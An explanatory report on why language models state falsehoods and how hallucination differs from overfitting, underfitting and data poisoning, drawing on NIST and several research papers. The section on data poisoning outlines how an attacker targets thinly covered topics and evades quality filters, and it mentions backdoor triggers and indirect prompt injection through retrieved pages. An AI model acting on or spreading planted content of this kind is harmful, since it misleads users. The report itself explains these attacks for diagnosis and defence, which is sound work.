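# Hallucination in language models and how it differs from overfitting, underfitting and data poisoning

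## What the four terms mean

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to generate text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek run on these models. Their answers are fluent but sometimes false, and a false answer of this kind is usually called a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different answers, each with the wrong title and year.

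The terms overfitting, underfitting and data poisoning also often come up when people try to explain a false answer. Hallucination describes an output, overfitting and underfitting describe how a model fits data, and data poisoning describes an attack. Because the terms describe different kinds of things, a single false answer can fall under more than one of them.

### How a language model produces text

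A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that may be whole words or pieces of words. For instance, a model may receive the word DEEPSEEK as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A simple routine then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next token.

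Suppose a model completing "The capital of Australia is" gives Canberra, the right answer, a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3. Greedy decoding always picks the likeliest token, so it outputs Canberra every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about three answers in ten are Sydney. Developers can adjust how strongly sampling favors likelier tokens with a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, the probability of Canberra rises to roughly 0.84 and that of Sydney falls to 0.16.

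Researchers disagree about how temperature affects errors. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), lists low temperature among the causes of false answers, whereas *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, by de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), associates high temperature with more errors. Both can be right, because lowering the temperature helps when the most likely token is true, as with Canberra, but only makes the error more regular when that token is false.

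The probabilities themselves come from training. Developers run real text through the model and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so as to lower a score called the cross-entropy loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.7 costs 0.36, a probability of 0.3 costs 1.20 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. Kalai and colleagues write the loss over whole texts as

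L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p

where p is the distribution of the training text, p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x, and E stands for the average.

Suppose that ten sentences in the training data begin "The capital of Australia is", and that seven of them end in Canberra and three in Sydney. A model that gives the two cities probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 on the final word. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 is much closer to the truth, but its average loss is higher, at 1.39. Training therefore pulls the model towards 0.7 and 0.3. The loss depends on the probability the model gives a text, not on whether the text is true. If seven of the ten sentences had ended in Sydney, training would have favoured Sydney just as strongly. The model learns the correct answer only indirectly, because most of what people write about Australia's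 capital is correct.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes false answers as "a natural result of the way generative models are designed" and gives next-token prediction as its example. Kalai and colleagues think that producing text one word at a time matters little, since human speakers do the same. They attribute errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language at all, and they prove that some errors follow even when the training data contain none. The two positions are similar, because NIST's underlying reason is also that models approximate the statistics of their training data, and next-token prediction is only one way of doing that.

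Developers train a model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses by far the most text, usually aims to minimise the loss above, and produces the base model. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to typical questions, and reinforcement learning, which scores answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Post-training can correct some of what the model learned in pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It can also worsen calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a model gives to statements match how often those statements are true. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, and less so afterwards.

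### Overfitting and underfitting

Developers identify overfitting and underfitting by comparing a model's error rate on its training data with its error rate on held-out data. Held-out data are examples they set aside before training to measure how the model does on new cases.

Suppose a team trains a model to sort customers' letters into complaints and enquiries, with 1,000 letters for training and another 1,000 held out. After three passes through the training letters, the model misfiles 80 of them (8%) and 100 of the held-out letters (10%). After thirty passes, it misfiles only 5 training letters (0.5%) but 190 held-out ones (19%). The model has overfitted, because its held-out error rose while its training error fell. It has become worse at sorting new letters by fitting the training letters more closely, perhaps because it now relies on coincidences in them, such as a surname that appeared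 in several complaints. A gap between the two error rates is not enough to show overfitting, since a small gap, like the two points after three passes, is ordinary.

Now suppose the team tries a cruder model that considers only the length of each letter. It misfiles 380 training letters (38%) and 390 held-out letters (39%). This is underfitting, since both error rates are high and nearly equal even though the other model's results show that there is a pattern to find. Kalai and colleagues give the example of using a straight line to separate the points inside a circle from those outside, which is impossible however many points one collects. They also allow for a model that could represent the pattern but has not learned it in training. Both cases produce high error on the training data, but the remedies may differ.

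For a language model, this error is usually the cross-entropy loss on held-out text, which, like the training loss, does not measure whether the text is true. Held-out text from the same websites contains much the same mistakes in similar proportions, so a model that gives Sydney a probability of 0.3 will score well. Good results on held-out text are evidence against overfitting, but they do not show whether the model's statements are true.

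A high error rate on new examples does not establish overfitting. A model that reproduces a thousand people's birthdays perfectly will do no better than chance on the next person's, and a looser fit to the first thousand would not have helped, because one person's birthday cannot be worked out from other people's. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, classes hallucinations as generalisation errors, meaning departures from what a fully truthful source would have answered. But Gumaan also grants that very large models can have almost no training error and still hallucinate on new inputs, and attributes this more to missing knowledge and unfamiliar questions than to poor generalisation in the traditional sense. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to equate false answers to new questions with overfitting.

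### Data poisoning and its adversary

NIST (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. NIST's 2024 guide adds that the purpose is to manipulate the model's outputs or operation. The taxonomy expressly excludes flaws that cause failures without an attacker, "such as inaccuracy".

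Data poisoning involves an adversary, but a writer's motive doesn't affect how a model trains on the text. If three sentences in the training data name Sydney as the capital of Australia, the loss is the same whether three careless writers or one saboteur wrote them. Kalai and colleagues call the careless case "garbage in, garbage out" and count it among the sources of error in base models.

An adversary changes which errors get into the training data and what a developer can do about them. Careless mistakes tend to be scattered across topics, and on well-covered topics true statements outnumber them. An attacker can pick a topic with little other coverage, word the lie so that it passes a quality filter, and try again once the filter improves. Cleaning the data helps against both, but with an attacker the developer also has to find out who was able to write to the dataset. Diagnosing poisoning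 requires evidence from the history of the data, because a false answer alone doesn't show whether someone caused it on purpose.

Data poisoning can have aims other than producing false statements. In the 2025 taxonomy, attackers may use it to make a generative system unavailable as well as to corrupt its output. They can also extract private information through backdoor poisoning, which plants a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. An attack that leaves the training data unchanged is not data poisoning, even if its results are similar. NIST has a separate entry for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a system is likely to retrieve while answering a question. The distinction matters for chatbots that search the web, because a false page can affect their answers without having been in the training data.

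A draft successor to the taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Hamin and colleagues (2026), is open for comment until 18 December 2026. It still sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but other vocabulary has changed. In announcing the draft, NIST (2026) used "SI", for super intelligence, and focused on attacks against agentic systems, which take actions as well as answer questions.

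### Rival definitions of hallucination

Hallucination has no agreed definition. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and they count an output as a hallucination if it contains at least one plausible falsehood. Gibberish and spelling mistakes do not qualify. Applying this definition means checking the output against the facts.

A common alternative, which Kalai and colleagues also discuss, defines a hallucination as output that has no grounding in the training data or the prompt. If the training data contain only true statements, every falsehood is a hallucination under this definition too, because it has no grounding. But real training data contain many falsehoods, and the two definitions can disagree. A model that repeats a popular myth is stating something false but well grounded. A model can also state something true but ungrounded, such as when it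 correctly guesses a stranger's birthday.

Researchers working on summarisation and translation introduced another test, which is whether the output is faithful to a text that the user provides. Gumaan defines an output as an intrinsic hallucination if it contains an assertion that contradicts the facts asserted in the input, and as an extrinsic hallucination if it contains an assertion that goes beyond the input and that no accessible source can verify. For example, if a document places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, a summary that places it in Rome is an intrinsic hallucination. A summary of an article about Paris that credits the city with the largest rainforest in Europe is an extrinsic hallucination.

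The intrinsic test does not depend on whether a statement is true. If the document had wrongly placed the tower in Rome, a summary that silently corrected this to Paris would be an intrinsic hallucination, even though it was true. The extrinsic test is less settled. Gumaan's formula checks only whether a statement follows from the input, so any true addition would count as a hallucination; the requirement that nobody can verify the statement appears only in the accompanying prose. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality, so two papers can both report a rate of extrinsic hallucination and have counted different things. As Gumaan notes, the task also matters, since an addition that spoils a translation may be welcome in a conversation.

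Whether a poisoned model's false answer counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. Suppose an attacker plants two hundred web pages falsely claiming that a minor politician once went to prison, and the pages end up in a model's training data. When a user asks about the politician, the model repeats the claim as fact. This is a hallucination if the term means a plausible falsehood, but not if it means ungrounded output, because two hundred training pages support the claim. The claim contradicts nothing in the user's question, so it is not intrinsic, and it conflicts with reality, so it is extrinsic in Kalai and colleagues' sense.

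The grounding definition gives no rule for how much support a claim needs when the training data conflict. If the data also included fifty honest profiles that record a blameless career, they would both support and contradict the claim. Training data conflict in this way on most real topics.

The definition by falsehood is more useful for comparing the causes of false answers, because it leaves open where the falsehood came from. In this report, *hallucination* therefore means a plausible false statement that a model presents as true. A *reproduced falsehood* is a hallucination that the model took from its training data or from a page it retrieved. Using this definition requires someone to check the facts. In Gumaan's measure, H(M, x) is 1 if model M hallucinates on input x, and 0 if it does not. The model's hallucination risk is the average of H over the inputs of interest, which can be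 estimated by checking a sample of answers. For example, 40 hallucinated answers in a sample of 1,000 give an estimate of 4%. The estimate depends on the questions as much as on the model. A model that invents details about obscure people will get a lower estimate if the test is about famous ones.

### Hallucination or confabulation

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, such as a voice in a silent room. De Boer and colleagues point out that a text model perceives nothing, and they prefer *confabulation*. Clinicians use that word when a patient, for instance one with dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome, fills gaps in recall with false memories. The patient does not intend to deceive and usually believes the story. De Boer and colleagues would keep "hallucination" for speech recognition, where OpenAI's transcription program Whisper sometimes inserts words that nobody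 spoke, especially during silence or unclear speech. Whisper does receive a signal that it can misread, so the comparison with hearing voices is closer, although the researchers stress that the similarity is in function, not experience.

NIST's 2024 guide also adopts "confabulation", and treats "hallucination" and "fabrication" as colloquial. In a footnote, it reports that some commenters object to the colloquial terms because they attribute human characteristics to machines. The same objection seems to apply to "confabulation", which, like "hallucination", comes from medicine. De Boer and colleagues themselves say that language models lack the kind of memory that fails in patients who confabulate, and that the models resemble these patients in behaviour but not in mechanism.

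The scope of "confabulation" matters more than its associations, and sources define that scope differently. NIST uses the word broadly, for false content, output that diverges from the prompt, and output that contradicts what the model generated earlier in the same context. De Boer and colleagues use it more narrowly, excluding cases where a model repeats an error from its training data, because such a model is "simply misinformed". *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats confabulation as one form of hallucination, in which a model lacks the knowledge to answer and gives arbitrary or mutually inconsistent answers when someone repeats the question.

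These usages classify the invented prison sentence differently. A model that has learned the planted claim thoroughly will probably repeat it every time a user asks. That answer counts as a hallucination under NIST's wording, but De Boer and colleagues' wording excludes it because of where it came from, and the narrowest usage excludes it because it does not vary. The narrowest usage is practical because one can test for variation without knowing the truth, but such a test will miss a false answer that the model gives consistently.

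### How the terms combine

NIST classifies false output and data poisoning separately. Its 2024 guide lists twelve risks of generative AI. Confabulation is one of them, and data poisoning comes under another, information security. In a footnote, NIST suggests grouping confabulation with the technical risks that arise from malfunction, and information security with misuse by humans. This division is sensible for an organisation deciding which team handles a problem, but a false answer may concern more than one team. NIST notes in the same footnote that some risks belong to more than one group, and warns in the entry on information security that malicious tampering with data could make the risks from a system's outputs worse.

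Surveys of hallucination often list overfitting as one of its causes, as Lamba and colleagues do under the heading "Overfitting and Memorization". This is coherent because the two terms name different things. Overfitting is a fault in how a model fits its data, and that fault can cause hallucination in the model's output.

However, the evidence in that entry is weaker than the heading suggests. Lamba and colleagues define overfitting as memorising particular examples instead of learning general trends, without comparing training and held-out error. Their example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, reproducing long training passages word for word. This demonstrates memorisation, but it doesn't show whether the model has become worse on new text, and the recited passages may be true or false. Data poisoning can also teach a model a planted claim without measurable overfitting, since a few hundred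 pages among billions will hardly change its loss on held-out text.

Each term therefore calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Term | What it describes | How to measure it | Does it imply intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | An output: a plausible false statement that a model presents as true | Check a sample of answers against reliable facts and count the false ones | No |
| Overfitting | A fit to the training examples so close that performance on new examples gets worse | Track both error rates during training: held-out error rises while training error falls | No |
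| Underfitting | A failure to capture a pattern that is there to learn | Look for high error on training and held-out data alike, where a better model does well | No |
| Data poisoning | An attack: deliberate tampering with training data to change what the model does | Trace where the suspect data came from, and compare the model with one trained without them | Yes, on the part of the attacker |

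## A birthday mentioned once: false answers from clean data

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight chatbot model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday. The prompt told the model to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

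Planted or mistaken data are an unlikely explanation. Few people have a reason to publish a false birthday for a computer scientist, and a model that had learned one prominent false date would probably repeat it. Three different answers look more like guesses about a date that appears rarely or never in the training data. The test can't confirm this, because it doesn't show what the data contained. DeepSeek-V3 had also gone through post-training, which may have changed how it responds. Kalai and colleagues offer a stronger argument. They prove that error-free training data do not prevent errors, and they show how to estimate a base model's error rate from its data.

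### Judging statements and producing them

The proof starts with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid, which looks easier than writing one. A model that produces only valid statements has, in effect, separated them from invalid ones. If the training data give no way to tell the two apart, the model can't reliably produce only valid statements. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by using any language model to classify statements as valid or invalid, and showing that the classification mistakes reappear as false output.

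Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, and let |V| and |E| be the number of statements in each. The distributions p and p̂ are the ones in the formula for the cross-entropy loss, except that p now gives probability only to valid statements. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in E.

Each test of the judge starts with a fair coin toss. On heads, the statement x is drawn from the training distribution, and the right verdict is "valid". On tails, x is drawn from E, with every false statement equally likely, and the right verdict is "error". The judge answers "valid" if the model's own probability for the statement, p̂(x), is greater than 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. Since 1/|E| is the chance of drawing any particular statement from E, this rule compares how likely the language model and the random draw are to produce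 x. The judge's share of wrong verdicts is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid".

Suppose the judge accepts a false statement. That statement comes up in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), so accepting it adds that much to err_iiv. But the judge accepted it because the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the statement adds more than twice as much to err.

The judge can also reject valid statements. Let B be the set of all statements at or below the threshold. Since the training text contains only valid statements, these rejections add p(B)/2 to err_iiv. The model gives B a total probability of p̂(B), and δ is the gap between p̂(B) and p(B). Very little of p̂(B) can belong to valid statements, because there are at most |V| of them in B and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, must belong to false ones. Adding the two kinds of mistake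 gives

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

For a single birthday, the bound can nearly equal the actual error rate. Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training data and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. It is right about every false date and wrong about the true one, which makes err_iiv one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The lower bound on the error rate is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

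Now suppose the model gives all its probability to one wrong date. It is wrong every time, but δ is 1 and the bound falls to zero. A model that always answers "I don't know" is never wrong, and its δ is also 1 if the training text always states the date. A large δ therefore removes the guarantee of errors, but the model may still make them.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

δ is a measure of miscalibration at a single threshold. It compares the share of training text that lies above the threshold with the share of the model's own output that does. One can estimate it by drawing samples of both and comparing the two shares.

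Pretraining tends to shrink this gap because the gap raises the cross-entropy loss. Suppose that statements above the threshold make up 80% of the training text but only 70% of what the model generates, so that δ is 0.1. Multiplying the probability of each of those statements by about 1.71, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to one, would bring the model's share to 80% and lower the average loss by about 0.026. Kalai and colleagues show that, in general, δ is the size of the slope of the loss at s = 1, where s is the factor that multiplies the probabilities above the threshold before rescaling. As long as δ is not zero, some small change in s lowers the loss, so training has not reached a minimum.

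This argument is about the result training should reach, and it assumes the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment. GPT-4's good calibration on multiple-choice questions supports the argument only indirectly, because the theorem concerns the probabilities of whole statements.

Calibration in this sense is also a weak requirement. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, and a model that gives every possible statement the same probability has a δ of zero, but neither is very useful. Because the theorem requires only this weak property, better predictions alone do not exempt a model from it.

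### Facts that appear once

The bound is hard to apply directly, because nobody knows err_iiv for a real model. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already found a way to estimate the error rate from the training data alone. Their method covers arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from patterns in other data, but not systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can get right by learning a rule. Kalai and colleagues liken learning a rule to telling cats from dogs in photographs, and learning arbitrary facts to working out each pet's birthday from its photograph.

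The estimate uses an idea of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher records ten birds: four sparrows, three crows, one heron, one wren and one owl. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next bird belongs to a new species is the share of sightings whose species appears exactly once, here three in ten. If a species has probability q, the chance that it is absent from N sightings and that the next bird belongs to it is q(1 − q)^N. Its expected contribution to the share of one-off sightings is q(1 − q)^(N−1), which is nearly the same. Summed over all species, the two expected values differ by at most 1/N.

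For birthdays, the corresponding figure is the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples. Kalai and Vempala call facts that appear only once "monofacts". The singleton rate estimates how often a new question will be about someone whose birthday the model has never seen.

For such a person, the training data contain no information about the date. One may as well imagine that someone draws the date at random after training has finished. By then the judge's verdicts on all 365 dates are fixed, and whatever they are, it can expect to be wrong half the time in the coin-toss test. Twice err_iiv is therefore at least about as large as the share of unseen birthdays, which the singleton rate estimates. Kalai and colleagues combine this with the earlier bound and show that, with a probability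 of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 appears because each question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The term with N, the number of training examples, allows for random variation in which facts the data include.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that a higher bound is impossible. They describe a calibrated model that memorises every birthday in its data and guesses evenly among all dates for everyone else. With the same 99% probability, its error rate is at most sr − sr/365 + 13/√N.

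Suppose the singleton rate is 20% in a set of 100 million training examples. Then 20 million people's birthdays appear once, and the other 80 million examples repeat the birthdays of better-known people. The theorem's guarantee depends heavily on the size of the dataset.

| Training facts | Correction for chance | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ | Maximum for the memorising model |
|---|---|---|---|
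| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100,000 | 32.9% | none | 24.1% |

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. This is a fair approximation for very large datasets. With a million facts the guarantee is less than half as strong, and with 100,000 it disappears. The model would not necessarily make fewer mistakes in those cases, because the theorem only sets a minimum error rate.

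The theorem's error rate is also an average over questions distributed like the training data, so people who appear often in the data also appear often in the questions. Someone who asks mainly about obscure people should expect a higher error rate.

Not every invented fact fits this explanation. Kalai and Vempala contrast posts about what somebody ate for lunch, half of which might appear only once, with the titles of published articles. Authors list their articles on CVs and websites, and indexes copy them, so most titles appear many times, and there is no statistical reason for a calibrated model to invent them. Kalai's dissertation title, which three chatbots got wrong, may well be such a case. If so, the errors have another cause, perhaps a limit on how much a model can store.

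Kalai and Vempala give two reasons to think that even a dataset the size of the web contains many facts only once. Developers remove duplicates from their data, and in many large collections the share of items that appear once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. The minutes of a local meeting, for instance, may record facts that nobody writes down again.

### Experiments with once-seen facts

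Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested these ideas on models whose training facts they controlled. They began with bigram models, simple language models that choose each item based only on the one before it. The facts were film records, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Miao and Kearns varied the share of records that appeared once by changing how unevenly they copied the records before drawing a training sample of 10,000. Each model then generated 10,000 records, and the researchers counted the false ones.

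As the share of once-seen records went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model's rate should have risen faster, by close to one percentage point for each point of increase in the share. But the models' miscalibration also grew with that share, and because the theorem subtracts miscalibration, the result is compatible with the theorem. Miao and Kearns found that the size of the effect varied a good deal with the model and the data. They draw conclusions only about its direction and don't treat the theorem as an exact formula.

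The bigram results probably mix two causes of error. After the genre "drama", a bigram model can pick the year of any drama in its data, because it no longer has access to the title. It can therefore join true pairs into a false record even when it has seen every item many times. This weakness of the model is a form of underfitting. Miao and Kearns note that models with a longer memory hallucinated less, although hallucination was still related to once-seen facts.

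In a sample of fixed size, fewer once-seen facts usually also means fewer different facts, so the model has less to keep apart. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of once-seen items from the effect of variety in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, a study of how models propose new materials. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 10,000 examples that always covered the same 5,000 combinations of chemical elements. They varied only the share of examples whose combination appeared once, from 0% to 40%. The model's rate of correct new proposals still rose with that share. The experiment didn't measure hallucinations, but it shows that once-seen items themselves affect what a model produces beyond its data.

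Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four larger models on 10,000 invented biographies, which included details such as birth date, home town and employer. The models again hallucinated less, and learned faster, when fewer biographies appeared only once in the dataset.

The researchers then made the models less calibrated on purpose. In the best-known of these tests, about 28% of the biographies in the training set appeared once. They trained T5-Small, a small Google model, normally for two-thirds of the run, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each for the last third. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Miscalibration rose, and accuracy on direct questions, such as a named person's birthday, stayed about the same. Without the repeats, that accuracy kept improving slowly, but the hallucination rate stayed high.

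The 40% figure depended on the model and on when in training the examples were repeated. Repeating examples late in training also helped T5-Large, but it made hallucination worse in two versions of GPT-2. In those models, repeating examples at the start worked better, reducing hallucination by 8–10%. Repeating them at both the start and the end made little difference to any of the four models. Miao and Kearns attribute the contrast to architecture, since the T5 models have a separate component for reading the input and the GPT-2 models don't. Most of today's chatbots are built more like GPT-2, so the 8–10% figure is probably more relevant to them.

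The hallucination rate in these tests also measures what a model writes when it isn't asked a specific question. Repeating some biographies makes the model more confident about them, so it writes about them more often and writes less often about facts it has barely learned. This doesn't help a user who asks about somebody else. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may become biased towards the repeated facts.

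Miscalibration can also increase hallucination. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, repeated the bigram test with invented facts about people, foods and places. Out of 25,000 possible statements, 2,000 were true, and each model trained on a sample of 200. Repeating some examples, which concentrates probability on statements the model has seen, reduced hallucination only modestly, and more repeats did not always reduce it further. The researchers also added random noise to the model's counts, a way of protecting private information in the data. Hallucination rose steadily as they added more noise, because noise spreads probability over statements the model has not seen.

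Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, offer a theory that fits this contrast. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. If all the training statements are true, a model can't hallucinate without innovating. They also prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate, provided that true statements are rare among all possible ones and the data give no hint about which unseen statements are true. Giving up calibration therefore doesn't help a model avoid hallucination unless it also stops producing unseen statements.

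### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala write that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", although their paper's title suggests that it is. Others have argued that hallucination is inevitable. The best-known argument, in *Hallucination is Inevitable* by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), does not involve rare facts or calibration.

Xu and colleagues imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a function f that a computer program can compute. By their definition, a model hallucinates if its answer to at least one question differs from f's, however long it trains. This is broader than defining hallucination as a plausible falsehood, because it also includes gibberish.

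Their proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models in some family, at every stage of training, as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on, and list all possible questions in the same way. They then choose f so that the correct answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question also differs from the answers of all earlier models on the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. The same reasoning works for a list that contains only one model, so for any model there is some f for which it gives wrong answers.

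The argument is weakest when applied to real questions. Xu and colleagues construct f to contradict the models, and their proof gives no reason to think that birthdays, or most things people ask about, behave like that. A very simple program can store a finite list of birthdays and look them up. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't account for errors on problems that a model has the computational power to solve, and recalling a birthday is surely one of those. They also exempt models that consult a database or a search engine, because such models get information about f from outside their training examples.

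Their argument is stronger for tasks that need a lot of computation. A model with limited computation can't list every string of n letters when n is large, because even with a two-letter alphabet, the number of strings doubles with each added letter.

A model can also be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely give a wrong answer. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept a version of the theorem but point out that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose that half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth will give a wrong answer to fewer than one user in a million. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can bring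 the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes. For arbitrary facts, however, "enough" data must contain nearly all the facts people will ask about.

Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. This is consistent with their theorem, because such a system doesn't match the distribution of ordinary text and so has a large δ. The theorem applies to calibrated models, which pretraining tends to produce, but later training can move a model away from calibration.

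Xu and colleagues partly anticipate this reply. They grant that a model may say "I don't know" any number of times and that one that never answers never hallucinates. But they argue that once a model answers a question outside its training data, one can choose an f that makes the answer wrong. That is true, but it only shows that the model would be wrong in some imaginable world. Estimating how often it is wrong in the actual world requires different evidence.

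The more serious objection to abstention is that a model may withhold too many correct answers. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) studies this problem for yes-or-no questions in formal mathematics. If a system of axioms is powerful enough, as it is for ordinary arithmetic with addition and multiplication, no program can answer "yes" to every statement the axioms prove and "no" to every statement they refute, even if it may abstain on all the others. A program that is never wrong must therefore sometimes abstain on a question that has a definite answer. Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case result and doesn't predict how often real chatbots hallucinate. The limit also doesn't apply to simpler systems, such as arithmetic with addition alone.

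A model that guesses the birthday of someone it has never seen will be right about once in 365 attempts, so declining to guess loses only one correct answer for every 364 errors it avoids. Getting a model to decline is difficult, though, and it is harder when the tests that developers rely on give no credit for declining.

### Why cleaning and regularisation don't help

Developers often respond to false answers by cleaning the training data, but here there is nothing false to remove, because the theorem assumes that every training statement is true. Removing duplicates, a common form of cleaning, might even do harm. If a birthday appears only on two copies of the same page, removing one copy leaves a fact that the model sees once. Miao and Kearns argue from their experiments that developers shouldn't remove duplicates by default, although they accept that doing so helps prevent overfitting.

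Deleting the facts that appear only once is no better. It would bring the measured singleton rate down to zero, but the data would no longer be a random sample, so the rate wouldn't estimate anything. Users would still ask about the people whose birthdays were deleted, and the model would have seen none of those birthdays.

Where facts are not wholly arbitrary, preventing hallucinations may also prevent correct discoveries. In their experiments on materials, Uzunoglu and colleagues found that a higher share of examples seen only once in training led gpt-oss-20b to produce more hallucinations, but also more correct formulas that were absent from its training data. Both come from the probability that a model gives to unseen statements. If half of the plausible candidates are true, we should expect about one hallucination for each discovery. Models can't discover birthdays this way, but a developer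 who trains a single model both to recall such facts and to propose new formulas can't treat every guess as a defect.

Regularisation refers to techniques that reduce overfitting, and the memorising model in Kalai and colleagues' proof hasn't overfitted. For a birthday it has never seen, it gives each date a probability of 1/365, and its average loss on held-out data is 5.90. No other distribution can be expected to give a lower loss, yet the model's answers about such people are wrong 364 times in 365.

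A looser fit would only make the model less reliable about the birthdays it has seen. Ramesh and colleagues' work on privacy gives some idea of the effect. They used differential privacy, which adds noise during training and limits how much any single example can influence a model. It differs from ordinary regularisation, but it also stops a model from fitting individual examples closely. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles too recent to be in its original training data, then had it write articles on the same subjects. For articles about AI, 37.7% of the claims passed an automated fact check after normal training, compared with 33.8% under moderate privacy protection and 31.6% under stronger protection. The gap between normal training and moderate protection was not statistically significant on every test, but human raters also found more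 unsupported claims in the protected model's articles.

In a smaller experiment, the same researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without privacy protection, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. Under the strictest privacy settings, it failed to learn even facts that appeared 60 times in each pass.

More data can help only if it contains the missing facts or repeats the rare ones. Das and Srivastava prove that a larger dataset doesn't by itself eliminate hallucination in a model that keeps producing statements it has not seen. If a birthday is recorded somewhere, letting the model look it up is a more direct remedy. Kalai and Vempala point out that a database of facts can be useful even if it contains only facts from the training data, because a model with limited capacity may not store everything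 in that data. If no accessible source gives the date, the only truthful answer is "I don't know".

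## Tests that reward guessing

SimpleQA is a quiz of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues used the results of two OpenAI models on this quiz to illustrate why hallucination persists after post-training.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

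The older model, o4-mini, has slightly higher accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly), so it would rank first on a leaderboard that uses accuracy alone. But it also gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

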